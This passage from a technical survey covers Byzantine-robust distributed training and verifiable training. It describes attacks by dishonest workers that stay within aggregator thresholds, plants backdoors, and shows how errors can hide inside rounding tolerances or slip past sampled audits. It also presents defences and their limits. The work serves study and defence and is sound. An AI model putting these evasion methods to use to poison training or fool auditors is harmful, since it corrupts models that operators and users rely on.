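If e is instead random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.999 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.001. The long-run variance v of w satisfies v = 0.999²v + 0.001², so v is about 0.0005 and the standard deviation of w is about 0.022. The constant error moves w about 45 times as far as noise of the same size. It also raises the loss by 0.05, which is 2,000 times the average increase from the noise.

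Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 shrinks the spread caused by the noise to 0.007, but w still settles at −1.0 under the constant error. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) gives the general result that a well-chosen learning rate lets training converge when there is no constant bias, but training with a constant bias reaches only the neighbourhood of a solution.

An attacker can produce this error without sending any unusual report. If a fifth of the workers report 0.5 too much, the plain average rises by 0.1. When the honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly a third of them are further from their mean than the false reports are.

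### Reports that pass as honest

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, used this principle to build an attack. For every parameter, the dishonest workers report the honest mean plus z standard deviations. If z is small enough, some honest reports lie further from the mean, and a rule that discards outliers discards those instead. When all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the correct results of the workers it controls, without seeing the honest reports.

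Baruch and colleagues choose z by finding how far the false value can be from the mean and still become the median. Their example has 50 workers, 24 of them dishonest. A majority is 26, so the dishonest workers need two honest workers whose values lie beyond the false one. That leaves 48 of the 50, or 96%, on the side nearer the mean. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, so z is 1.75.

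This value of z is somewhat too high, because only the 26 honest workers have normally distributed reports. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the formula that counts only honest workers. It puts 24 of the 26 honest values on the mean's side of the malicious value, which makes z about 1.43. The chance that at least two honest values lie beyond the malicious value is only about 28% at 1.75, compared with about 60% at 1.43. The difference has little effect on the attack, because when fewer than two lie beyond it, the median lands on or beside the highest honest values, which are also far from the mean.

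Krum fails for a different reason. Suppose ten of 51 workers are dishonest and shift every entry by one standard deviation, and the honest entries vary independently with a variance of 1. For a model with d parameters, the squared distance between two honest reports is about 2d. The squared distance between a false report and an honest one is also about 2d, with d from the honest worker's noise and d from the shift. But the false reports are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum, in the version that Baruch and colleagues tested, scores each report by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest reports, and selects the report with the lowest score. An honest report scores about 78d, but a false one scores about 60d because nine of its neighbours are identical to it, so Krum selects a false report.

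Bulyan uses Krum to choose a set of reports, then trims that set. With 12 dishonest workers out of 51, all 12 false reports may be among the 27 that Krum chooses, which would raise their share from 24% to 44%.

The experiments used 51 workers. In one, a small convolutional network with about a million parameters learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the attack, about 20% of the workers shifted their reports by one standard deviation. The table gives the share of the original accuracy lost under each rule and the accuracy this implies.

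| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 20.9% accuracy when every worker shifted its report by one standard deviation. Krum did about as badly when only a fifth of the workers were dishonest. Even with 5% dishonest, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

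The plain mean did best because it diluted the attack, moving by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The four rules ranked in the same order on the MNIST digits, with 12 dishonest workers and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Plain averaging is still not a sensible defence, since the attacker can have one worker send an enormous vector.

Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors while keeping every entry within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On MNIST, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of test images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to about 95.3%, a drop that an operator could easily overlook. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 81% to 95% of images under the same three rules, but accuracy on ordinary images fell further, to between 52% and 56%.

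### Defences with a memory

A small, consistent error is easier to detect when the server considers each worker's reports over time. In the example where honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.5 and false ones are 0.5 too high, averaging each worker's last 100 reports reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. The false averages are still 0.5 too high, which is now ten standard deviations.

Worker momentum uses this effect. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server subtracts its previous result from each new report, shortens any difference longer than a set limit, and adds the average of these differences to the previous result. The server uses every report, but a single outlier, honest or malicious, can move the result only a little.

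In one test, 25 workers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and five of them were dishonest and used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost a good deal of accuracy. Momentum generally helped, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

The remedy works only if the same workers are dishonest throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group can be dishonest in each round, a worker's history does not show whether it is honest now, and no algorithm of this kind can converge to the optimum. DRACO does not have this limitation because it corrects each step separately.

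Attackers can also use information from earlier rounds. Özfatura and colleagues assume an attacker who can work out the server's previous result. The dishonest workers send reports close to that result, so that clipping barely changes them, and add an error perpendicular to a reference direction built from earlier updates. Centred clipping had withstood the earlier attacks, but this one reduced test accuracy by up to 33%.

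### Reversing the direction of training

Most robust rules limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient, but they don't guarantee that the two point in broadly the same direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits this gap. A small step lowers the loss only if the two vectors broadly agree in direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. If the true gradient is 0.2 and the permitted error is 0.3, the result can be −0.1, and the model moves the wrong way. The risk grows as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches remains.

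In their attack, inner-product manipulation, the dishonest workers send a negative multiple of the honest mean. In one of their examples, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three dishonest workers report −0.1. For each report, Krum adds up the squared distances to the four nearest other reports. The sum is 0.0244 for each false report, and the lowest sum for an honest report is 0.0304. Krum therefore selects −0.1, and the model moves away from the minimum.

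If the three workers had instead reported −2.2, about ten times the honest mean with its sign reversed, Krum would have selected the honest report of 0.14, so the larger false value would not have done the same damage.

Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them dishonest. Krum failed when the false reports were small multiples of the honest mean, and even when they were its exact opposite, but it withstood reports ten times as large. Krum's inventors, Blanchard and colleagues, had missed this vulnerability because they also reversed the gradient in their tests but scaled it to a large length. DRACO's tests also relied on large errors, but DRACO has a proof that covers small ones.

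The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, depends on which side of the honest values a false value lies, but not on how large it is. If three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two dishonest ones report −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. With 12 dishonest workers out of 25, attackers can reverse the median's direction on average when every entry of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the noise. A statistical defence therefore does not automatically survive large errors when almost half the workers lie.

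### Attacks on rules for many parameters

Stronger rules avoid leeway that grows with √d. The server finds the direction in which the reports vary most. If the variance there exceeds a threshold based on the honest variance, the server removes the reports furthest out or gives them less weight, then repeats the search. The earlier small-error attacks had little effect on these rules.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found a weakness in how people run robust aggregators. Finding the direction of greatest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical versions therefore split the vectors into chunks of about 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

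The HiDRA attack puts all the false reports for a chunk at one point, just close enough to the honest mean to keep the variance below the threshold. If a fifth of the workers are dishonest and the threshold is about 4.5 times the honest variance, this point can be about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest mean. The filter then removes nothing, and the chunk's average moves by about 0.9 standard deviations. If the noise is equal in all directions, an honest report is typically about 32 standard deviations from the mean of a 1,000-parameter chunk, so the false reports' distance does not make them stand out.

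The damage comes from repeating this in every chunk. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, so the total error is √320, or about 18, times as long as the error in one chunk. The leeway grows with √d again, which the stronger rules were supposed to prevent.

In the experiments, 20 of 100 workers were dishonest. The attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, while the earlier attacks lowered it by less than five percentage points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 62 points, or by 26 if the attackers knew only their own workers' gradients.

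Kolluri and Saxena then helped to design a defence called RandEigen, described in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). RandEigen filters whole vectors instead of chunks. It first uses random weights to compress each report into a much shorter vector, whose length grows only with the logarithm of d. The compression roughly preserves distances and lets RandEigen find the direction of greatest variance quickly. RandEigen then removes reports at random, with a higher probability for those further out in that direction, and stops when the variance settles. Because RandEigen has no fixed threshold, HiDRA cannot keep its perturbations within a known limit.

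With 20 of 100 workers dishonest, RandEigen kept accuracy on MNIST at 93.4% under the HiDRA attack, while accuracy with the chunked filter fell to 9.8%. RandEigen took about two seconds per step to combine the workers' reports, compared with 37 for the chunked filter. Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Lee and colleagues say that HiDRA fails partly because it fits its false reports closely to the old threshold, and an attack designed for RandEigen might do better. Their proof assumes that fewer than one worker in twelve is dishonest. At that limit, it guarantees that the rule's output is, on average over its random choices, within about 116 standard deviations of the honest mean, measured in the noisiest direction. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters, but it is far too loose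 to explain the accuracy in the experiments. They also leave aside attacks that add only a little bias at each step, and their tests include neither *A Little Is Enough* nor inner-product manipulation.

A harmless use of the same idea suggests that this gap matters. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) describes a way for members of a federation to prove that a language model has learned from their data. The members train on text with a hidden statistical pattern, which a test can then detect in the model. RandEigen filtered out most existing patterns of this kind. Huang and colleagues therefore adjusted the members' updates to lie close to ordinary ones, and the pattern survived the filter and built up over many rounds. When 13.3% of the data carried the pattern, the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance was about 5 in 100 billion.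 A harmful change that is equally small and consistent might also survive.

### Reading a test result

The same result can mean different things for the two kinds of defence.

| Result | Exact defence | Statistical defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy survives a very large error | Weak evidence, since a median might do as well | Rules out only a crude attack |
| A small error changes the parameters | Refutes the claim, if two honest runs match | Normal, and no breach of the guarantee |
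| The parameters match the honest run exactly | Supports the claim for the errors tried | Says little about other errors |
| A small, consistent error ruins accuracy | Refutes the claim | The guarantee may hold but be too weak to be useful |

These readings assume that no more than f workers lied. When an exact defence fails, the tester also has to determine whether the method or the program is at fault. If the lenient rule from the start of this section accepted a report of 3.93, the fault would be the programmer's 1% allowance, and the proof for the majority vote would still hold.

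The most informative result for statistical defences is the last one in the table. Xie and colleagues argue that a limit on distance is not enough to keep training on course, though they do not dispute the theorems about the median and Krum. An operator who relies on such a limit therefore needs to know how far a permitted error could move the finished model if it pointed the same way at every step. In the example with the loss 0.05w², a permitted error of 0.1 allows a shift of 1.0. If the loss were ten times flatter, the same error would allow a shift of 10.

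## Rounding differences and checking by recomputation

An exact defence compares reports from workers given the same parameters and data, and assumes that honest workers return the same answer. On real hardware they often don't, because two different processors can carry out a training step correctly and still return gradients that differ in their last few digits.

### Why honest machines disagree

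Computers store most numbers used in training in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

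Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example of how the order of addition can change a result in the number formats that training uses. The numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 add up to about 23.382813. Adding them in this order in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375. The two 32-bit totals differ by only 0.000002, but the first lies just above the midpoint between neighbouring 16-bit numbers and the second lies exactly on it, so they round in opposite directions.

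A gradient involves a huge number of such sums. A graphics processor splits each one among parallel threads, in a way that depends on its number of cores, its memory and the software library. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that even on one device, arranging the same numbers differently in memory can change the order in which they are added.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia processor. With the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, repeated runs on the same type gave identical models, but runs on different types gave models whose parameters moved further apart as training went on.

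When a server coordinates the training, rounding differences between workers do not build up in this way, because every worker starts each step from the server's parameters. A defence therefore only has to allow for the differences from a single step. The whole run can still drift from an honest run on other hardware, since one changed digit affects every later step.

### What rounding does to an exact defence

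DRACO's repetition code takes a majority vote that counts only exact matches. Suppose three workers should report 3.9, and the server receives 3.900001, 3.899999 and 3.8, of which only the last is false. Because no two reports match, DRACO's counting method cancels the first two against each other and returns the third, so the server uses the false value. Choosing the most common report would not help, because in a group of five, two colluders sending the same false value would outvote three honest workers whose values differed slightly.

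Two honest computations of a long gradient are unlikely to match exactly, even if rounding rarely changes any single entry. If each entry independently has a one-in-a-million chance of differing, two honest gradients for ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, will match in every entry about once in 60,000 attempts.

Rounding affects the cyclic code too, since its decoder needs a cut-off for deciding which of the calculated errors count as zero.

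A vote can allow for rounding differences by treating reports as matching when they are close enough. Suppose honest reports never differ by more than 0.00001, and the server accepts any report that has at least f others within that distance. In a group of 2f + 1 workers, at most f of them dishonest, the server accepts every honest report. It accepts a false report only if that report is within 0.00001 of an honest one, because at most f − 1 of the other reports can be dishonest.

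The server's error is then no larger than the tolerance, whereas under robust averaging it depends on how much the workers' data differ. But the defence is no longer exact, and a dishonest worker can add an error just below the tolerance at every step. In the earlier example with the loss 0.05w², a constant error of 0.00001 would move the parameter by 0.0001. In a network with millions of parameters, an attacker can combine many more small changes.

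An operator whose machines are all of one type can often avoid rounding differences through software settings. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *TAO* that such settings added only 0.3% to the running time of the language model Qwen3-8B. However, some operations have no deterministic version on some processors, and the settings cannot make different types of processor produce identical results.

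### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If honest machines return the same bits, settling a dispute takes very little computation. Verde uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to several providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power looks for the first operation on which they differ.

The providers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and the optimiser's stored values, and send the referee only their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Suppose two providers dispute a job of 8,000 steps and send 20 hashes at a time:

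1. They send a hash for every 400 steps. The first mismatch is at step 2,800, so the dispute began somewhere after step 2,400.
2. They rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They then rerun the first disputed 20 steps and send a hash for each one.
3. For the first disputed step, they list every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
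4. If the inputs match but the outputs do not, the referee carries out that operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong. If the inputs differ, it compares them with the earlier result they should have come from, which both providers have already agreed on.

Each provider repeats 421 steps, about 5% of the job. Storing 100 checkpoints at a time reduces this to about 1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters it takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

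The referee accepts the right result if at least one provider is honest, so f + 1 providers are enough. If every provider is dishonest, the referee rejects all but one of the conflicting results and accepts a wrong one. The scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues, in which the server questions workers about parts of their sums, also needs f + 1 copies. Its server may have to compute several whole gradients, while Verde's referee computes one operation per dispute.

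When training uses a server, the server could act as referee. All the workers start each step from the same parameters, so the server could go straight to the list of operations.

### Fixing the order of the additions

A single different digit changes a hash completely, so Verde works only if honest providers get results that match in every bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that carries out each operation in the same order on every processor. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, because they do not affect one another, but adds the products within each entry one by one in a fixed order.

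This leaves part of the processor idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than the standard library.

| Model | Processor | Extra time, running the model | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

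The larger model did better on the 40 GB A100, partly because large matrices have enough entries to use the processor fully. Arun and colleagues also put less effort into optimising some of the operations that DistilBERT uses.

The percentages probably understate the slowdown for a large training run. They compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, but large models commonly train in faster 16-bit formats, which RepOps did not yet support. RepOps also guaranteed agreement only when each provider used a single processor. Splitting a model across several processors means adding up results from different processors, and the order of those additions has to be fixed too.

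With RepOps, DRACO's majority vote works as its proof assumes, but the overheads multiply. Tolerating five dishonest workers requires eleven copies of each gradient, and RepOps adds 67% to the time for each copy, so the total is about 18 times the computation of ordinary training. Using a referee instead of a majority vote reduces this to six copies, or about ten times the computation.

### Copying another machine's rounding

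Srivastava and colleagues keep the processor maker's fast operations and remove the differences between machines afterwards. Their trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. An auditor later repeats the run on other hardware. The two sets of results usually differ only in the extra digits, which the rounding removes.

Occasionally the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log and rounds 2.5001 down to 2.

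If the auditor copied the trainer's rounding direction every time, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while the auditor computes 2.9999. Rounding down would give the auditor 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only if its result was far enough from the rounded value. Otherwise it records a neutral value, and the auditor rounds as usual.

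With this method, every pairing of the three processor types produced identical 32-bit parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to change only 20 to 25 roundings per step, fewer than one in ten million. But nobody can predict which roundings will need changing, so the log has to cover every value. For ResNet-50, the log took 96 megabytes per step after compression. The full run of 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 images has about 78,000 steps and would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs, for a network whose parameters fill less than 100 megabytes.

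The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose some of the roundings. If the trainer knows which hardware the auditor will use, it can find the results that lie near a rounding boundary and choose which way to round each one. Twenty-five such choices allow more than 33 million different outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every outcome still comes from the right data and settings. They also found that rounding differences changed the model much less than shuffling the training data did. It is still an open question what a trainer could achieve by choosing its roundings carefully.

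Arun and colleagues raise a different objection, that nothing guarantees rounding errors will stay within the extra digits. The method is also awkward for a vote among many workers, because one would have to finish first and publish a log for the others to follow.

### Setting a tolerance from measurements

TAO lets machines disagree and puts a limit on the difference for each operation. One such limit comes from theory. After m additions, the rounding error is at most

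mu / (1 − mu)

times the sum of the numbers' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, about six parts in 100 million for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, the limit is 0.024% of that total. This assumes that every rounding goes the same way. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, and a probabilistic version of the limit, roughly 4u√m, allows only 0.0015% and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

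The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of processor, and recorded how much the results of each operation differed. They kept the whole distribution of differences as well as the largest one, so an attacker cannot push every entry to the maximum. They multiplied the recorded values by three as a safety margin. For the two language models they measured, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

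To test the limits, they simulated an attacker that adds small errors to operations throughout a model and tunes those errors to change the model's answer. The table shows the attacker's highest success rate across the groups of target answers.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured differences, tripled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theory, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
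| Theory, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

A limit on rounding differences can be mathematically sound but too loose to protect the result. The measured limits stopped every attack and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

When a result exceeds a limit, TAO narrows the dispute to one operation, much as Verde does. If that operation's output exceeds the theoretical limit, a single check proves the fault. If it exceeds only the measured limit, several machines have to repeat the operation and vote. In these cases, TAO's tolerance for rounding differences means that most of the machines must be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest provider.

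The experiments covered single runs of finished models. In training, an attacker can add an error just below the limit thousands of times.

### How much harm fits inside rounding error

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rounding errors with the changes an attacker would need to make in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Their system, AFTUNE, checks the work of a cloud provider that fine-tunes or runs a model for a client. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and the provider records the values at the edges of every block. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the provider cannot tamper with, later recomputes selected blocks and checks that the results match the recorded values within a tolerance.

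The number format made a large difference. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits, so one rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is about six parts in 100 million.

Jin and colleagues first looked for the smallest harmful changes to activations, the values that one layer of a model passes to the next. Harmful changes could be smallest near the output, because they pass through fewer layers there. With bfloat16, many harmful changes were about the size of ordinary rounding errors or smaller, so any tolerance that excluded them would also reject honest results. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest harmful change. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking a model's outputs. They add that the attack would be difficult in practice, because the provider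 would have to solve an optimisation problem while the user waited for an answer.

Changes to trained parameters were easier to detect, because planting a backdoor or a chosen mistake required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors from recomputing a block, even with bfloat16.

This result gives less assurance against a gradual edit than against a single large one. Each check starts from the parameters that the provider recorded at the beginning of the block, which already include any error that passed in earlier blocks. If a harmful change were 1,000 times the tolerance, an attacker could try to spread it over 1,000 blocks, though honest training in between might undo some of it.

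In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack closer to this one. Their system sets measured limits on the difference between the provider's gradients and the auditor's. It compares gradients because later operations, such as clipping large updates, can hide a deviation in the parameters. It compares the whole distribution of differences because a single distance can miss a large change to a few entries. The attacker knew the limits and pushed the gradients in a chosen direction while staying within them. The attack never succeeded against OVIG on the language, image and diffusion models tested, although it defeated each of three older auditing methods in at least one setting. These results do not prove that every error within the limits is harmless, because they cover only the attacks tested.

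### Checking only a sample

Recomputing an entire run at least doubles the work, so most audits check a random sample. Before learning which blocks the auditor will check, the provider must commit to all its records by sending their hashes. Otherwise, it could compute those blocks correctly and tamper with others.

Suppose a run has N blocks, the provider has tampered with t of them, and the auditor checks c. The tampering goes undetected if all the checked blocks are honest, which has probability

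(N − t)/N · (N − t − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − t − c + 1)/(N − c + 1)

In Jin and colleagues' example, the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, and the auditor has a 65% chance of detecting this by checking ten. If the provider tampers with only one block, the chance falls to 1%.

Sampling is good at catching a provider that skips work throughout a run, but less reliable when the provider tampers with a single step. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would expose it only 50% of the time. The random checks that Gupta and Vaidya proposed for gradients have the same weakness.

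Recording the evidence for AFTUNE also made training the eight-billion-parameter Llama model 18% to 36% slower and took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks reduced both figures but left fewer blocks to sample, which makes a small attack harder to find.

Su and colleagues cut storage further by keeping records only at the ends of long intervals. On a Qwen3 model, intervals of 2,000 steps reduced the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996 compared with recording every step, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. With fixed training settings, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When the researchers reused the limits with other data sets and processors, this rate was at most 1.1%. A committee makes the final decision, and a majority of its members must be honest.

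Sampled checks can also be exact. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the parameters at every update and replays a random sample of the steps. For a language model with two billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The checking program runs alongside the trainer's own, which presumably avoids most differences between types of hardware. In the fast version, however, the guarantee depends on the trainer being unable to copy or alter a deliberately obscured program. Liu and Sharma describe this as an engineering assumption.

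### Codes for noisy numbers

Some codes are designed to tolerate rounding. They model each result as the correct value plus a small amount of noise and, in a few places, a much larger error. The decoder tries to find and remove the large errors and leaves the noise in place.

In *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) locate and correct errors using two checksums for each row and column of a matrix. Suppose a column should contain 3, 5 and 2. Its plain sum is 10, and its weighted sum is 1·3 + 2·5 + 3·2 = 19. If a fault turns the 5 into a 9, the plain sum is too large by 4 and the weighted sum by 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the second entry is wrong, and subtracting 4 corrects it. Rounding makes both sums slightly inaccurate, so the program ignores discrepancies below a threshold.

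In tests on one type of graphics processor, the code corrected all single errors with 18% to 29% extra time, and all pairs of errors with 24% to 37%. Shi and colleagues designed it for hardware faults, which are not chosen to evade its checks. An attacker could add 1, −2 and 1 to the three entries of the column without changing either checksum. A dishonest machine could also compute new checksums to match its false result.

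DRACO's cyclic code deals with dishonest machines by spreading the work over several workers, but rounding can make its decoder identify the wrong worker as dishonest. With six workers and f = 1, the decoder compares the directions of two wave strengths. Each worker corresponds to a different angle between them, and these angles are 60 degrees apart. Noise shifts the measured angle, so the decoder is guaranteed to identify the right worker only if the error in the two strengths is at least about four times as large as the noise. With 45 workers, the angles are only 8 degrees apart, and the error must be at least about 29 times as large as the noise. If the error is smaller, the server may discard an honest report and keep the false one.

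With f = 1, this affects only small errors, so the damage is limited. Decoding becomes less reliable when there are several dishonest workers. Borah and Harshan (2025), in *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing*, study a similar code based on Fourier transforms and prove that it removes all the errors if arithmetic has infinite precision. Their decoder calculates a value for each worker that should be zero if the worker is dishonest. On real machines, noise makes all the values non-zero, so the decoder picks the workers with the smallest values, and an honest worker may be among them. In simulations with 31 workers, up to eight of them dishonest, the results became less accurate as the number of dishonest workers grew when noise was high.

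Borah and Harshan reduce the problem by combining evidence from many entries of the result. The same workers are dishonest in every entry, but the noise varies, so averaging the decoder's calculations across entries makes the dishonest workers easier to identify. Colluders can respond by corrupting different entries. Borah and Harshan found that colluders can do the most damage when some of them add no error at all.

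*Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers*, by Borah, Harshan and Sharma (2026), examines a version based on cosines, which is more stable when some reports are missing. This version, too, removes errors completely only if there is no rounding noise. If the operator knows which workers are less reliable, it can give them positions in the code where errors are easier to locate, but these are not the best positions for keeping the data private from those workers.

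### What "identical" means under each remedy

Each remedy promises a different kind of agreement with the honest run.

| Remedy | What honest machines agree on | What a dishonest machine can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of operations | Every bit | Nothing, if a referee has one honest result to compare or a vote has an honest majority |
| Rounding log | Every bit, after the auditor follows the log | Choose the direction of some roundings |
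| Measured tolerance | Each operation or gradient, within a limit | Add errors below the limit at every step |
| Code for noisy numbers | The decoded result, apart from noise | Add errors close to the noise, and sometimes get an honest worker blamed |

Only a fixed order preserves DRACO's original guarantee that the model is the same with or without an attack, because it defines a single correct result for every step. A rounding log also gives exact agreement, but only with a run that depends on the trainer's hardware and rounding choices. An honest trainer with other hardware could have produced a different model.

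When a check tolerates small rounding differences, there is no single honest model to compare with. A full check can establish only that each step was within the tolerance of what an honest machine would have computed from the same starting parameters. Thousands of such steps can still lead to a model that no honest run would have produced, if the permitted errors all push in the same direction.

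## Combining repetition with robust averaging

Full repetition needs 2f + 1 copies of every gradient, while robust averaging needs only one but leaves an error. Several schemes combine the two by making a few copies of each gradient, which removes or weakens most false reports, and then applying a robust rule to what remains.

### A vote in each group

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, describe a scheme with five steps:

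1. Before training, the server divides the n workers at random into n/r groups of r workers, where r is odd.
2. At each training step, every worker in a group computes the gradient on the same share of the batch.
3. The server takes a majority vote in each group, which gives one gradient per group. If no value has a majority, it uses a vector of zeros.
4. It divides these gradients into a few clusters and averages each cluster.
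5. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the cluster averages and updates the model.

The first three steps are the same as in DRACO's repetition code, except that r can be much smaller than 2f + 1. Dishonest workers can therefore capture a group by forming a majority in it and deciding its vote. The last two steps limit the damage. Averaging within clusters reduces the noise in the honest gradients, and a captured group spoils only its own cluster.

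Suppose 10% of a large number of workers are dishonest. With r = 3, they capture a group if it contains two or three of them, which has probability

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With r = 5, they need at least three of the five places:

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The table applies this calculation to 1,050 workers, 105 of them dishonest.

| Copies of each gradient | Chance of capturing a group | Groups | Captured groups, on average |
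|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,050 | 105 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 350 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 210 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 150 | 0.4 |

DRACO would need 211 copies here. In DETOX, every two extra copies divide the chance that a group is captured by about three, so with ten times as many workers, about four more copies would be enough to keep the number of captured groups the same.

Rajput and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If at most one worker in 80 is dishonest and r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ f, then with probability at least 1 − δ the dishonest workers capture no more than 1 + 2 log₂(1/δ) groups. For f = 100, this means 17 copies instead of DRACO's 201, and at most 14 captured groups with 99% probability. The theorem is very conservative. With 8,000 workers, 100 of them dishonest, and r = 5, direct calculation gives an average of only 0.03 captured groups.

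They also bound the error of the final update. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its distance from the true gradient is at most a constant times

σ · √(ln(1/δ) / b)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient on a single example and b is the number of examples in the batch. The share of dishonest workers does not appear in this bound, and no rule can do much better even without an attack. However, the proof requires 128 ln(1/δ) clusters when the final rule is the geometric median. That is about 590 clusters for a probability of 98%, and so at least 1,770 workers even with three copies of each gradient.

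### Accuracy and speed

The experiments were much smaller, with 45 workers, five of them dishonest, and three copies of each gradient. Rajput and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG13 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories. The dishonest workers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which hides a small shift within the normal spread of the gradients. The table shows accuracy on test images.

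| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45% | 80% | 17% | 43% |
| Bulyan | 43% | 77% | 11% | 47% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44% | 86% | 9% | 60% |

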